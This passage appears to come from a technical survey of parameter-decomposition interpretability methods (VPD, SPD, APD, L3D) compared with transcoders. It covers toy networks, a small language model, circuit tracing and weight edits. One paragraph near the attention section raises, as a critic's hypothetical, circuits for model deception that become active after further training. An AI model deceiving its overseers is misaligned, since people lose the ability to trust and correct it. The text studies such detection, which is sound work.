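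Grouping after training also makes VPD's ablation test stricter than it needs to be. Suppose two subcomponents of one mechanism cancel out on some input. If the masks scaled both by the same amount, the output wouldn't change, and the mechanism would count as unimportant on that input. But VPD masks them separately during training, so it can remove one without the other, which changes the output, and both have to count as important. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes substantial problems. They suggest that a future method could group subcomponents during training and mask each group as a whole.

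They rarely used clustering in their study of a language model, because they found most subcomponents interpretable without it, and they didn't tune α carefully. That was reasonable for a first study, but it means that most of their evidence from the language model concerns pieces of single matrices, whereas the original argument for working in parameter space was that a component could span several.

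### Which subcomponents belong together

*Coactivation*, or how often two subcomponents are important together, is one possible criterion for grouping them. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ten criteria on 20 existing decompositions (15 from SPD and five from VPD) of toy networks with up to three layers. Mayner had predicted that the best criterion would be Fisher similarity, which compares subcomponents' effects on the network's output.

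The correct groups were known, and pieces in different layers that served the same feature counted as one mechanism. Mayner gave every method the right number of groups and scored the results on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance level. Coactivation scored 0.99 and Fisher similarity scored −0.01. Two other gradient-based criteria scored 0.25 and 0.21.

That is strong evidence that coactivation can reassemble mechanisms across layers in simple networks. But these networks have no attention, so the test couldn't reveal the problem with links between tokens. The score of 0.99 also used unrounded importances. Rounding them at 0.01, the default cutoff in VPD's clustering algorithm, lowered the average to 0.76, though the gap shrank to about 0.07 when Mayner averaged over different numbers of groups. Mayner compared criteria and didn't test the description-length algorithm, which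 would also have to determine the number of groups.

Coactivation did no better than chance on 27 artificial decompositions in which Mayner had planted the correct groups, while Fisher similarity scored 0.36. Mayner regards this as a special case because these decompositions contained no usable coactivation signal.

Mayner also grouped the subcomponents of the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. Nobody knows the correct groups in that model, so Mayner tested how well a limited number of groups could preserve its predictions. Coactivation did better than the two main alternatives, both gradient-based criteria. For example, when the prompt was "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", removing the selected coactivation groups cut the log-probability of "her" by 14.2 nats, compared with less than 2 for the groups chosen by either gradient-based criterion. Restoring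 only the coactivation groups recovered nearly all of the prediction, while restoring only the gradient-based groups recovered none of it.

The coactivation groups also disturbed unrelated text more, so part of their larger effect may come from more general damage to the model. The test also favors coactivation, because VPD trains the importances to predict which removals leave the output unchanged. None of these scores measures whether the groups cross layers. The results support coactivation as the best available criterion, but they don't show that it finds whole mechanisms in a language model.

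### Eight circuits in one rank-one matrix

Rank overstates the complexity of a mechanism spread over layers, and it can also make several mechanisms in one layer look like a single simple one. *Ping pong computation in superposition* gives the clearest example, a hand-designed network that stores many small circuits and uses exactly one on each input.

The design divides each layer's neurons into blocks. The input puts some numbers in block i and carries labels for two blocks, i and j. In the next layer, the label for j gives every block except j a large negative bias, so ReLU sets those blocks to zero and only block j passes on a result. The layer after that uses the label for i to send the result back to block i, and later layers continue to alternate between the two blocks. Each pair (i, j) can have its own weights and biases, so each pair acts as a separate circuit, and the blocks set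 to zero add no noise.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a version with 64 circuits in layers only 21 neurons wide. Each circuit has rank one in a given layer, and groups of eight share the same source neurons or the same target neurons. Suppose that two circuits both read neuron 1. One sends three times its value to neuron 2 in the next layer, and the other sends five times its value to neuron 3. As columns of weights leaving neuron 1, they add up as follows:

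(0, 3, 0) + (0, 0, 5) = (0, 3, 5)

The sum still reads one direction and writes one direction, so it has rank one. The sum of all eight circuits in a group also has rank one, so it looks as simple as any one of them, although it does eight different jobs on eight kinds of input.

Only VPD's frequency penalty favours splitting the sum, as with the input matrix of the absolute-value network. If the penalty fails to split it, clustering can't do so afterwards, because clustering only merges subcomponents.

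This hand-designed network shows that rank can fail in principle, but not how often it fails in trained networks. The VPD subcomponents that seemed to do unrelated jobs for positive and negative readings suggest that the problem isn't purely theoretical. Bushnaq and colleagues describe both the rank limit and the frequency penalty as proxies. A short description of the weights in use isn't necessarily a short description of what those weights compute. They say the field still lacks a principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

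### Measures that don't refer to layers

Braun and colleagues suggest one candidate, a variant of the *local learning coefficient*. It comes from singular learning theory, which studies how many different settings of a model's parameters work almost equally well. The coefficient, λ, describes the region of parameter settings near a trained network whose loss is within ε of the network's own. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. A smaller λ means more of the parameters can vary without raising the loss much. The definition uses only the loss and the parameter vector, so the coefficient doesn't depend on how the architecture divides the weights into matrices.

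The invented mechanism shows why this is attractive. In the one-layer version, if its strength s varies around 1 while u and v stay the same, the loss is proportional to (s − 1)². It stays below ε for a range of s whose width is proportional to √ε, which gives a learning coefficient λ of ½. In the two-layer version, the strengths s₁ and s₂ can vary separately, but only their sum affects the output, so the loss is proportional to (s₁ + s₂ − 1)². The settings that keep the loss below ε form a strip whose width is again proportional to √ε, so λ is still ½, even though the summed rank is twice that of the one-layer network.

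This isn't enough to build a decomposition method, because the coefficient assigns a number to a region of parameter space but doesn't determine how to divide the weights into components. Wang and colleagues (2024) refined it to measure how freely weights can vary on a subset of the data, but the researcher has to choose the subset, whereas APD automatically identifies which inputs each component is needed for. Braun and colleagues offer the idea as speculation and report no experiments with it.

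Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, take a different approach, which they call L3D. It looks for directions in parameter space that strongly affect the output on some inputs and barely affect it on others. For each input, L3D takes the network's output on another, randomly chosen input as a reference. It measures the difference between the two outputs and computes the gradient g of that difference with respect to every weight. Then it learns a set of directions, or *subnetworks*, a few of which should be enough to reconstruct any such gradient:

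g ≈ Σ_i d_i (e_i · g)

The vector e_i measures how much of subnetwork i the gradient contains, and d_i is the subnetwork's direction in parameter space. The sum includes only the subnetworks with the largest values of e_i · g.

In the two-layer version of the invented mechanism, a small increase in s₁ has the same effect on the output as an equal increase in s₂. The gradient with respect to (s₁, s₂) is therefore always a multiple of (1, 1), so a single direction covers both layers. To this extent L3D, like the learning coefficient, treats the split mechanism as one mechanism.

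But as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* points out, L3D reconstructs gradients, not weights. The two can point in quite different directions. The weights (2, −1, ½, 1) compute the absolute value, as do (1, −1, 1, 1), and the part that handles positive inputs is (2, 0, ½, 0). On the input 3, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is (1.5, 0, 6, 0), because a small change to the smaller weight has the larger effect. That direction is the most efficient one for adjusting the mechanism, but subtracting it doesn't remove the mechanism cleanly. L3D's subnetworks also don't have to add up to the network's weights, so the method gives up the requirement that limits feature splitting in APD and its successors.

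Chrisman and colleagues first tested L3D on the toy model with five features in two dimensions. L3D found five subnetworks, each of which encodes and decodes one feature, in directions almost parallel to the correct ones. The reconstructed gradients had an error of 19%, which the researchers attribute to interference when several features are present at once. Moving the weights along one subnetwork mainly changed the outputs for the matching feature, and moving them far enough switched that feature off. The researchers warn that switching off a computation is harder in networks whose loss varies in a more complicated way.

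They consider that model too easy because each weight in it serves only one feature, so they built three harder toy models in which circuits share weights. They report that L3D recovered the known subnetworks almost perfectly across the series. They also applied L3D to a transformer and an image classifier, but describe those results as preliminary.

These results are encouraging for decomposing a network without assigning each unit to a layer, but they don't establish that L3D is independent of layers. To keep the computation manageable, L3D restricts its subnetworks to low rank, using a factorization that depends on how the weights are arranged in arrays. It also shares APD's weaknesses of relying on gradients and requiring the researcher to choose how many subnetworks to keep.

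So no one has yet shown that either candidate solves the problem. A direct test would be to build pairs of networks that compute the same function using the same mechanisms, with each mechanism contained in a single layer in one network and spread over several layers in the other. A method that doesn't depend on layer boundaries should find matching units in both networks and rate them as equally simple.

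## Both kinds of unit tested on one language model

Toy networks can show whether a method recovers a known answer, but not whether its units are useful in a network whose mechanisms nobody designed. Researchers tend to test activation methods and parameter methods on different networks, which makes the two hard to compare. Bushnaq and colleagues used both on the same small language model. They trained transcoders to imitate its MLPs and decomposed its weights with VPD, which tests subcomponents by removing the unneeded ones in random and deliberately damaging combinations.

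The model is a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each layer has six attention heads and 3,072 MLP neurons. The decomposition covers the 24 weight matrices inside the layers, which contain about 28 million parameters, and leaves out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores.

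VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available. By the end of training, 9,972 were *alive*, meaning their causal importance averaged more than one millionth. On average, 205 had a causal importance above zero at each token.

| Layer | Alive subcomponents | Important per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| All | 9,972 | 205.0 |

The 205 subcomponents amount to fewer than nine per matrix, in matrices whose rank can be as high as 768. Together they contain at most about 790,000 numbers, less than 3% of the weights the researchers decomposed, so a description of one prediction is short.

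### How much of the model the pieces reproduce

A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. The original model's loss is 2.71, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 6.7%. Bushnaq and colleagues also measured the loss using only the subcomponents, without the remainder Δ, under several kinds of mask.

| What the masks keep | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
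|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every subcomponent | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, plus random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

*Pretraining compute recovered* is the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the masked model's loss. The original trained for 100,000 steps, so a score of 11.8% means the masked model predicts text about as well as the original did after 11,800 steps. Loss falls more slowly as training goes on, so a loss difference of only 0.01 can correspond to nearly 18% of the compute.

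The 26.9% score comes from a run with random masks, which keep half of each unimportant subcomponent on average. That run therefore uses much more of the network than the 205 subcomponents that are supposed to explain a prediction. With only those 205, the score is 11.8%, and the typical probability of the correct token falls from 6.7% to 5.3%.

Bushnaq and colleagues compare these scores with the GPT-4 autoencoder's 10%, and note that VPD replaces every layer instead of one. They warn that the comparison assumes both models were trained about equally efficiently. GPT-4 is so much larger that it would be unsafe to conclude much from the similar numbers.

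Masks chosen to do damage give a worse result. The researchers measured how far the masked model's predictions diverged from the original's (0 would mean no difference), letting the search for damaging masks run for different numbers of steps:

| Steps of search | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is much worse than this uniform model because it gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original model. Yet the search can change only subcomponents that VPD has labelled at least partly unimportant.

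Some of this could be harmless noise, although the search had to use the same r values for all 128 texts in the batch. The researchers suspect that a better search during training could make the decomposition substantially more robust.

### The comparison with transcoders

There is no obvious common unit for comparing VPD with transcoders, so Bushnaq and colleagues counted in three ways:

- **Active units per module.** A module is one transcoder or one weight matrix.
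- **Active units per MLP output.** This allows for the fact that VPD uses two matrices for each MLP, while a cross-layer latent writes to several layers.
- **Numbers stored in the active units.** A per-layer latent has a reading and a writing direction with 768 entries each, or 1,536 numbers. A subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840. So does a first-layer latent in a cross-layer transcoder, which reads once and writes to all four layers.

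They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the loss rose. For a given number of units, the loss rose less with VPD than with per-layer or cross-layer transcoders, whichever way they counted the units.

But this test favours VPD, which trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on each MLP's output. The researchers therefore trained new transcoders on the final output as well.

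They then had to choose each transcoder's input. A *clean* input is the residual stream as the original model computed it, while an *error-propagating* input already contains the errors of the transcoders before it. If each transcoder did exactly what its MLP does, the choice would make no difference. They also tried replacing one MLP at a time.

| Units | Rise in loss, clean inputs | Rise in loss, error-propagating inputs |
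|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on clean inputs | As low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on error-propagating inputs | 1.6 to 2.2 | As low as 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD no longer does best under every condition. With 16 active latents per layer and clean inputs, for example, per-layer transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But transcoders that did well under their training conditions did very badly under the other conditions, and cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were the least fragile, raising the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when they replaced a single MLP and by 0.56 to 0.99 when they replaced all four.

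Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained on error-propagating inputs learn to correct one another's mistakes as well as imitate the MLPs. A low loss is therefore poor evidence that a transcoder has found the MLP's own computation. VPD's results were nearly the same under all the conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this partly to VPD's use of the original weights and nonlinearities, and partly to training that exposes it to many kinds of partial removal.

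Only the first of those reasons is about parameters. Transcoders might also become more stable if they were trained on a random mixture of clean and error-filled inputs. The researchers trained separate transcoders for each condition, so their results can't distinguish the benefit of using parameters from the benefit of varied training. The transcoders also trained on less data, 500 million tokens compared with about 13 billion over VPD's 400,000 steps.

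### Readable units and feature splitting

The researchers measured readability with *intruder detection*, an odd-one-out test like the one Cao and colleagues ran. Random guessing scores 20% on both tests. For VPD, they counted a text as activating a subcomponent if the subcomponent's causal importance on that text was high enough.

When importances below 0.1 were ignored, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as latents from transcoders with standard training, and better than latents from transcoders trained on the final output. They scored much lower when the small importances were included. The cutoff seems fair, since ignoring the subcomponents below it raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

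However, causal importance comes from the predictor, which takes as input activations from the whole model and the whole text. One query subcomponent in layer 1 responds strongly to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but its importance is high mainly when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", a narrower pattern that is easier to name. The score therefore measures the coherence of the situations in which the network depends on a subcomponent, and these can form a cleaner category than everything the subcomponent responds to.

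The test for feature splitting used four VPD runs with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas it should have grown if adding subcomponents led to splitting. The loss and the number active per token also hardly changed. The count of subcomponents in use includes any that activate at least once per million tokens, so it isn't directly comparable with the figure of 9,972, which uses average importance. When the researchers enlarged transcoder dictionaries from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, nearly all the additional latents came into use.

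That is good evidence that VPD doesn't simply use all the capacity it is given. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have seen the same result in every model they have decomposed with VPD or SPD.

They also checked whether units in a smaller run had several counterparts in a larger one, counting two units as a match if the cosine similarity of their writing directions was above 0.5. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one match in the larger one, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents for VPD. The VPD result is weaker than it looks, because subcomponents with no match would also lower the percentage.

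Many probably had none, judging by a comparison of runs that differed only in their random seeds. The researchers paired each unit with the most similar unit in another run and averaged the similarities:

| Units | Average best match |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, standard training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, standard training | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on final output | 0.44 |
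| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on final output | 0.35 |
| VPD, reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, writing directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |

Before training, VPD's directions have an average best match of about 0.13, and whole subcomponents about 0.01. Whole subcomponents score lower because both their reading and writing directions have to match. VPD finds similar numbers of units from run to run, but often different ones. Its units therefore don't meet the standard Leask and colleagues set for sparse autoencoders, which requires a canonical set of units to be unique. Standard transcoders come closer to meeting this standard, although their number of latents depends on the budget.

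Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and consider faithfulness more important than agreement between seeds. If they are right, it would be a mistake to call any one run's subcomponents the network's mechanisms. A researcher making a claim about a particular subcomponent would also need to check whether an equivalent appears in other runs.

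### Attention spread over several heads

Transcoders replace MLPs and take attention patterns as given. VPD decomposes the query and key matrices too, so it can help explain why a head attends to a token. Layer 1, the second of the four, has 15 alive query subcomponents and 48 alive key subcomponents. If we leave out the small remainder, the score that head h uses to decide how much token t should attend to an earlier token s is a sum over pairs of them:

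score_h(t, s) = Σ_c Σ_k (v_c · x_t) × (u_c^h · R u_k^h) × (v_k · x_s)

Here c runs over the query subcomponents and k over the key subcomponents. The first factor is how strongly token t activates the query subcomponent, and the last is how strongly token s activates the key subcomponent. The middle factor is how well the two subcomponents match in head h. R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens, so a pair of subcomponents can favour nearby tokens over distant ones. With 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, there are 720 pairs to examine.

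None of the query or key subcomponents lies entirely in one head. That alone is weak evidence of shared computation, because the model stores the query matrices of all six heads as one large matrix. A subcomponent of that matrix has one reading direction and a writing direction with a separate piece for each head, and VPD has no term that favours using fewer heads. Decomposing each head's matrix separately would have prevented any subcomponent from crossing heads. Subcomponents can span heads but not layers because each one must lie within a single stored matrix.

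Interventions provide better evidence. Head 1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a "previous-token head", but other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent whose interaction, in several heads, is strong at short distances and weak or negative at long ones. The query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%. Removing that query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect. On individual prompts, deleting only this pair's contribution to the attention scores had a similar result.

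So the whole layer's previous-token behaviour depends largely on one pair of subcomponents, whereas an account based on heads would divide it among several heads. The heads may still do different things with the tokens they attend to. They seem to read mostly different parts of the residual stream, but the researchers describe this evidence as weak.

The same query subcomponent also works with a different key subcomponent, which is important on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, and the distance varies by head. Head 4 seems to reach back many tokens, while heads 0 and 5 seem to reach back only a few.

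The subcomponent for verbs like "to be" is more localized, with most of its weight in heads 3 and 5. It works with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one that responds mainly to "there". Together, the three help detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are", though not very precisely, since a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

One critic objected that the approach depends on components mattering for only a few tokens, whereas the circuits most worth understanding may be useful on many. For example, circuits behind a model's deception might rarely be active on ordinary training text but become active much more often once further training has made the model deceptive. VPD's developers replied that VPD found the previous-token pair even though it is in use almost everywhere. They thought that VPD could in theory also separate two very common circuits that aren't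 constantly in use, because this would lower its training loss, but they didn't know whether it could in practice.

The reply shows that VPD can isolate one mechanism that is always in use, which is easier than telling several apart. The experiments don't show whether the query subcomponent shared between recent tokens and text boundaries is one piece or two that nothing required VPD to separate.

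### Tracing two predictions

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how subcomponents combine across layers to make a prediction. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for the smallest set needed for this prediction, once with damaging masks and once without.

| | Found with damaging masks | Found without |
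|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents | 150 | 6 |
| Probability of "her" with only these | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Probability under random masks | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Probability under damaging masks | 0.443 | Below 0.0005 |

Four of the six subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", through the attention heads of the last layer. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and raise the probability of a pronoun. Removing the last of the first four from the full model changes its top prediction to "his", so that pathway does affect the model's output.

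But the six give "her" a much higher probability than the original model does, because they leave out the parts of the network that support other words. When damaging masks partly restore those parts, the prediction collapses. The small circuit would look like an excellent explanation if it were tested only by running it alone. The larger set is more faithful but too large for the researchers to explain in full, and even its probability falls to 0.443 under damaging masks.

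They then repeated the analysis with "The prince lost his crown". Of the 150 subcomponents in the princess circuit, 95 appeared at the same positions in the prince circuit. Without damaging masks, they again found a six-part circuit, but its gender pathway was less specific and responded in both male and female contexts. When they ran that circuit on the princess sentence, it predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts male pronouns by default.

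The second example was the bracketed expression "< u , v >", where the model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing two MLP subcomponents together cut this to 0.046 and moved much of the probability to other closing marks, so the model seemed to retain the information that something needed closing, but not which mark was needed.

In this circuit, attention in layer 1 brings information about the opening bracket to "v", which helps activate a query in layer 2 that then attends to the bracket. A circuit with fixed attention patterns would leave out this step. The clustering algorithm also joined one value subcomponent in layer 1 with two in layer 2, all of which matter mainly on left angle brackets. Parameter components were meant from the start to allow units that cross layers, and this cluster is a small example, though VPD had to find its pieces separately.

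The researchers measured the connections in these circuits with gradients, which can seriously underestimate effects that pass through attention. The graphs also record how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a particular prompt, but not the function that relates them, so nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone.

### Rewriting one subcomponent

If subcomponents are pieces of the real weights, a researcher should be able to change one and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". A simple rule for colons wouldn't work, because most colons don't begin an emoticon.

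They found six subcomponents in layer 2's MLP output matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly to anything else. They chose one, kept its reading direction v, and replaced its writing direction u with the direction for the token "o":

W′ = W − (u + α û_o) vᵀ

Here û_o is the unit-length direction that raises the score of "o" in the model's final matrix, and α sets the strength of the edit. Subtracting u vᵀ removes the old subcomponent. α has a minus sign in front of it because v · x is negative at emoticons. If v · x is −2 and α is 3, the edited subcomponent adds 6û_o to the stream.

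The edit worked, and the researchers compared it with LoRA, a standard way of adapting a model by training a small low-rank addition to its weights. They trained the LoRA versions to predict "o" after the first character of an emoticon and to leave other predictions unchanged. Then they compared the side effects at similar rates of success:

| | Side effects within 20 tokens of the emoticon | Side effects on other text |
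|---|---|---|
| LoRA trained on 10 examples | Smaller than the manual edit's | Larger than the manual edit's |
| LoRA trained on 947 examples | Smaller than the manual edit's | Smaller than the manual edit's |

With enough examples, ordinary training produced a cleaner edit. The researchers say they cherry-picked the task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so other edits could easily go worse. On the other hand, the subcomponent edit was the first editing method they tried, and it ignores how the new direction affects the next layer.

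LoRA also benefited from the decomposition in this comparison, because the researchers chose its training examples by looking for tokens where the emoticon subcomponent was important. Without a decomposition, they would have had to find examples another way, which is easy for emoticons but could be hard for a behaviour with no obvious marker in the text. The researchers did not test an edit based on a transcoder latent, so the experiment shows that a parameter unit can be used to edit the model, but not that it works better than a transcoder latent.

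### Two facts in GPT-2 Small

In November 2025, before VPD, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* applied SPD, which uses only random masks, to GPT-2 Small. The paper used just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". SPD found 96 active subcomponents. In the first layer's MLP, two were active only for parts of Bryant's name and one only for "Woods".

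To test these, the researchers edited the original weights. For a subcomponent with reading direction v and writing direction u, both scaled to length 1, they removed whatever the full matrix did along that pair of directions:

W ← W − (uᵀWv) uvᵀ

This made the model much less likely to name the right sport for that athlete and had little effect on other examples, including a set of 100 synthetic facts. For Bryant, the edit worked best when it removed one direction for the first name and one for the surname. After the edit for Woods, the model could still complete "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods", so the edit had removed the link from the athlete to the sport but not the link from the sport to the athlete.

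They suggest that some facts originate in the first MLP, earlier than previous work placed them. But they acknowledge that other researchers have edited facts in places where the network doesn't store them, and the same could be true here. Two sentences are also far too few to show how the method would divide GPT-2 Small as a whole.

The same paper applies SPD to a toy transformer with two layers and one head in each. The model learned to continue a repeated sequence, like the heads in the "green door" example. SPD used one subcomponent for each query matrix and each key matrix, and 11 for the second layer's value matrix, which has to distinguish 128 tokens.

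In the second layer, the query subcomponent was active only at the last token and the key subcomponent only at the earlier token that the head copies. They belong to one mechanism but are never active at the same token, a case VPD's clustering algorithm can't detect. Even in a network this small, matching the outputs also didn't guarantee matching the steps that led to them. The decomposition reproduced the network's outputs almost perfectly, but its first-layer attention pattern differed noticeably from the original's (a divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer).

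## How the choice of unit changes what counts as a mechanism

Two descriptions of a network can give the same output for every input but divide the network into different numbers of mechanisms. The invented example below shows this with a single layer, small enough to work through each method by hand.

### Twelve rules or one rotation

The layer rotates a plane by a quarter turn anticlockwise, so it sends the point (a, b) to (−b, a). Its weight matrix is

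W = (0, −1; 1, 0)

The inputs are vectors of length 1 at 12 evenly spaced angles around a circle. The layer has no nonlinearity before or after it.

The layer's own coordinates provide two units, but these are no more special than any rotated pair of axes, because W is a quarter turn and has the same matrix in all of them.

A transcoder can use 12 latents, one for each input. If x_i is the i-th arrow, latent i can compute

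z_i = ReLU((x_i · x − 0.866) / 0.134)

Neighbouring arrows have a dot product of 0.866, so z_i is 1 for its own arrow and 0 for the other 11. Each latent writes the rotated arrow Wx_i, so the transcoder makes no error on the inputs. Four latents, one each for the positive and negative parts of the two coordinates, would make no error anywhere in the plane. But their activations add up to 1.24 on average, compared with 1 for the 12 latents, so the sparsity penalty favours 12. With inputs at 24 angles, it would favour 24. A sparse autoencoder trained on the layer's inputs would divide the circle in the same way.

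Singular value decomposition gives two rank-one pieces but no unique answer. A rotation stretches nothing, so both singular values are 1, and any two perpendicular directions v₁ and v₂ of length 1 will do:

W = (Wv₁)v₁ᵀ + (Wv₂)v₂ᵀ

Reading along the axes gives the first split below, and reading along the diagonals gives the second:

(0, −1; 1, 0) = (0, 0; 1, 0) + (0, −1; 0, 0)

(0, −1; 1, 0) = ½(−1, −1; 1, 1) + ½(1, −1; 1, −1)

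Both splits add up to W, and every piece has rank one. So parameter faithfulness and rank don't determine the subcomponents.

Counting how many pieces each input needs narrows the choice only a little. With the first split, the four arrows on the axes need one piece each and the other eight need both. With the second, all 12 arrows need both. But turning the first pair by 30 degrees gives another pair that does just as well, and if the inputs covered the whole circle, no pair would have an advantage.

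APD can avoid the choice by keeping W whole, as one rank-two component. If there are 1,024 components and each rank takes 10 bits to describe, for example, its description-length rule favours this because more inputs need both pieces than need exactly one. VPD's clustering step would merge two subcomponents for the same reason. Above 20 bits per rank, the two pieces would stay separate.

| Method | Units | In use on each input |
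|---|---|---|
| The layer's own coordinates | 2, arbitrary | 1 or 2 |
| Sparse autoencoder or transcoder | 12, or more with finer inputs | 1 |
| Singular value decomposition | 2, not unique | 1 or 2 |
| SPD or VPD before clustering | 2, not unique | 1 or 2 |
| APD, or VPD after clustering | 1 | 1 |

A broad enough definition of "mechanism" covers all of these. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, applies the word to activations, the units within them that represent things, or the transformations between them, when these are organised in a way that produces a behaviour. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers don't yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description.

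Still, the 12 rules and the rotation differ on new inputs, so they aren't equally good accounts of this layer. For an arrow halfway between two of the original 12, the two nearest latents each have an activation of about 0.75, and the transcoder's output points in the right direction but is 44% too long.

They also differ in what they imply about edits. Any change to W that alters the output for one arrow alters it for at least ten, because two different linear maps of the plane can agree along at most one line. Twelve latents wrongly suggest 12 settings that someone could change separately. Braun and colleagues use linear maps like this one to argue that parameter components resist feature splitting.

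The 12 latents may still be the right units for describing a later layer. If that layer turns each angle into a different word for the hour, its computation does have 12 separate cases.

### Features as whatever activates a mechanism

Braun and colleagues think that parameter components could also settle what a feature is. They object to three existing definitions:

- **Any function of the input.** This makes "cat or car" as much a feature as "cat".
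- **Any property that people can interpret.** This rules out features for concepts that people don't yet have.
- **Any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.** This defines something in one network by reference to another, and may leave out features with several dimensions.

Braun and colleagues propose that features are properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms. Suppose a network has one mechanism that raises the score of "purr" in texts about cats and another that raises the score of "engine" in texts about cars. Then "cat" and "car" are both features, but "cat or car" isn't, because no single mechanism activates on just those texts. They acknowledge that it would be a feature if the network had a mechanism for the combination.

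The test is harder to apply when the network does the same thing in both cases. Suppose it raises the score of "insurance" in texts about cats and in texts about cars. If u is the direction for "insurance", the weights that do this are

u(v_cat + v_car)ᵀ = u v_catᵀ + u v_carᵀ

The left side is one rank-one piece and the right side is two. A text about only one of the subjects needs one piece either way, so SPD's loss doesn't favour either description. VPD's penalty on frequently needed subcomponents favours the two-piece description. Whether "cat or car" is a feature of this network therefore depends on a penalty whose form was found largely by experiment.

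The rotating layer's one component is in use at every angle, so by this definition "three o'clock" isn't a feature of the layer, even though anyone could read the hour from its activations. This makes sense if we want to know what the layer does, but it is odd if we want to know what information its activations contain.

Some of the confusion arises because researchers use "feature" for both a direction in activation space and the property it stands for. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a representation's *vehicle*, the thing inside the system that carries information, and its *content*, the thing outside the system that the representation is about. Braun and colleagues' proposed definition treats features as content.

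Philosophers have long asked what makes a representation stand for cats rather than for cat-shaped things. The definition doesn't settle this question, because if every cat-shaped thing in the training data is a cat, both properties activate the same mechanism.

### Steps and representations

Braun and colleagues generalize from the linear-map example and think of parameter components as steps in the network's algorithm, not as representations of properties of the input. In the rotating layer, "turn by 90 degrees" is a step and "the arrow points to three o'clock" is a representation. A step can apply to many representations, each of which can go through many steps.

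Braun and colleagues expect steps to explain how representations are arranged. For example, the Albert Einstein latent that Leask and colleagues took apart points partly in the same direction as latents related to physics. Braun and colleagues contend that this is because the network applies its physics-related mechanisms to whatever lies in that direction, so a model that didn't use those mechanisms on Einstein would be less likely to represent him there. This is plausible, but they report no test of it.

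The contrast is cleaner for autoencoders than for transcoders, whose latents are also steps, though not necessarily the ones the original layer takes.

### Directions inside a parameter decomposition

Parameter and activation methods are closer than their names suggest. If subcomponent c is u_c v_cᵀ, the output of its matrix is

Wx = Σ_c (v_c · x) u_c

Each v_c is a direction in the activations entering the matrix, and each u_c is a direction in the activations leaving it. Splitting the weights into rank-one pieces therefore also gives two sets of activation directions and a rule for how one leads to the other. For a mechanism of higher rank, the individual directions may mean nothing. In the rotating layer, for example, the plane is meaningful, but the pair of directions used to span it is arbitrary.

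Conversely, Cao and colleagues point out that a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition in their framework. A latent that reads e_i and writes d_i corresponds to the rank-one matrix d_i e_iᵀ, which applies only when the latent's ReLU is active. But these matrices don't have to add up to the original weights. In the rotating layer, the matrices for the 12 latents add up to about 45 times W.

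Cao and colleagues argue that weights and activations have to be analyzed together. A weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and the weights alone don't show which pieces the network uses on real inputs. Activations can show this, so their method, ASPD, uses the same latents for both.

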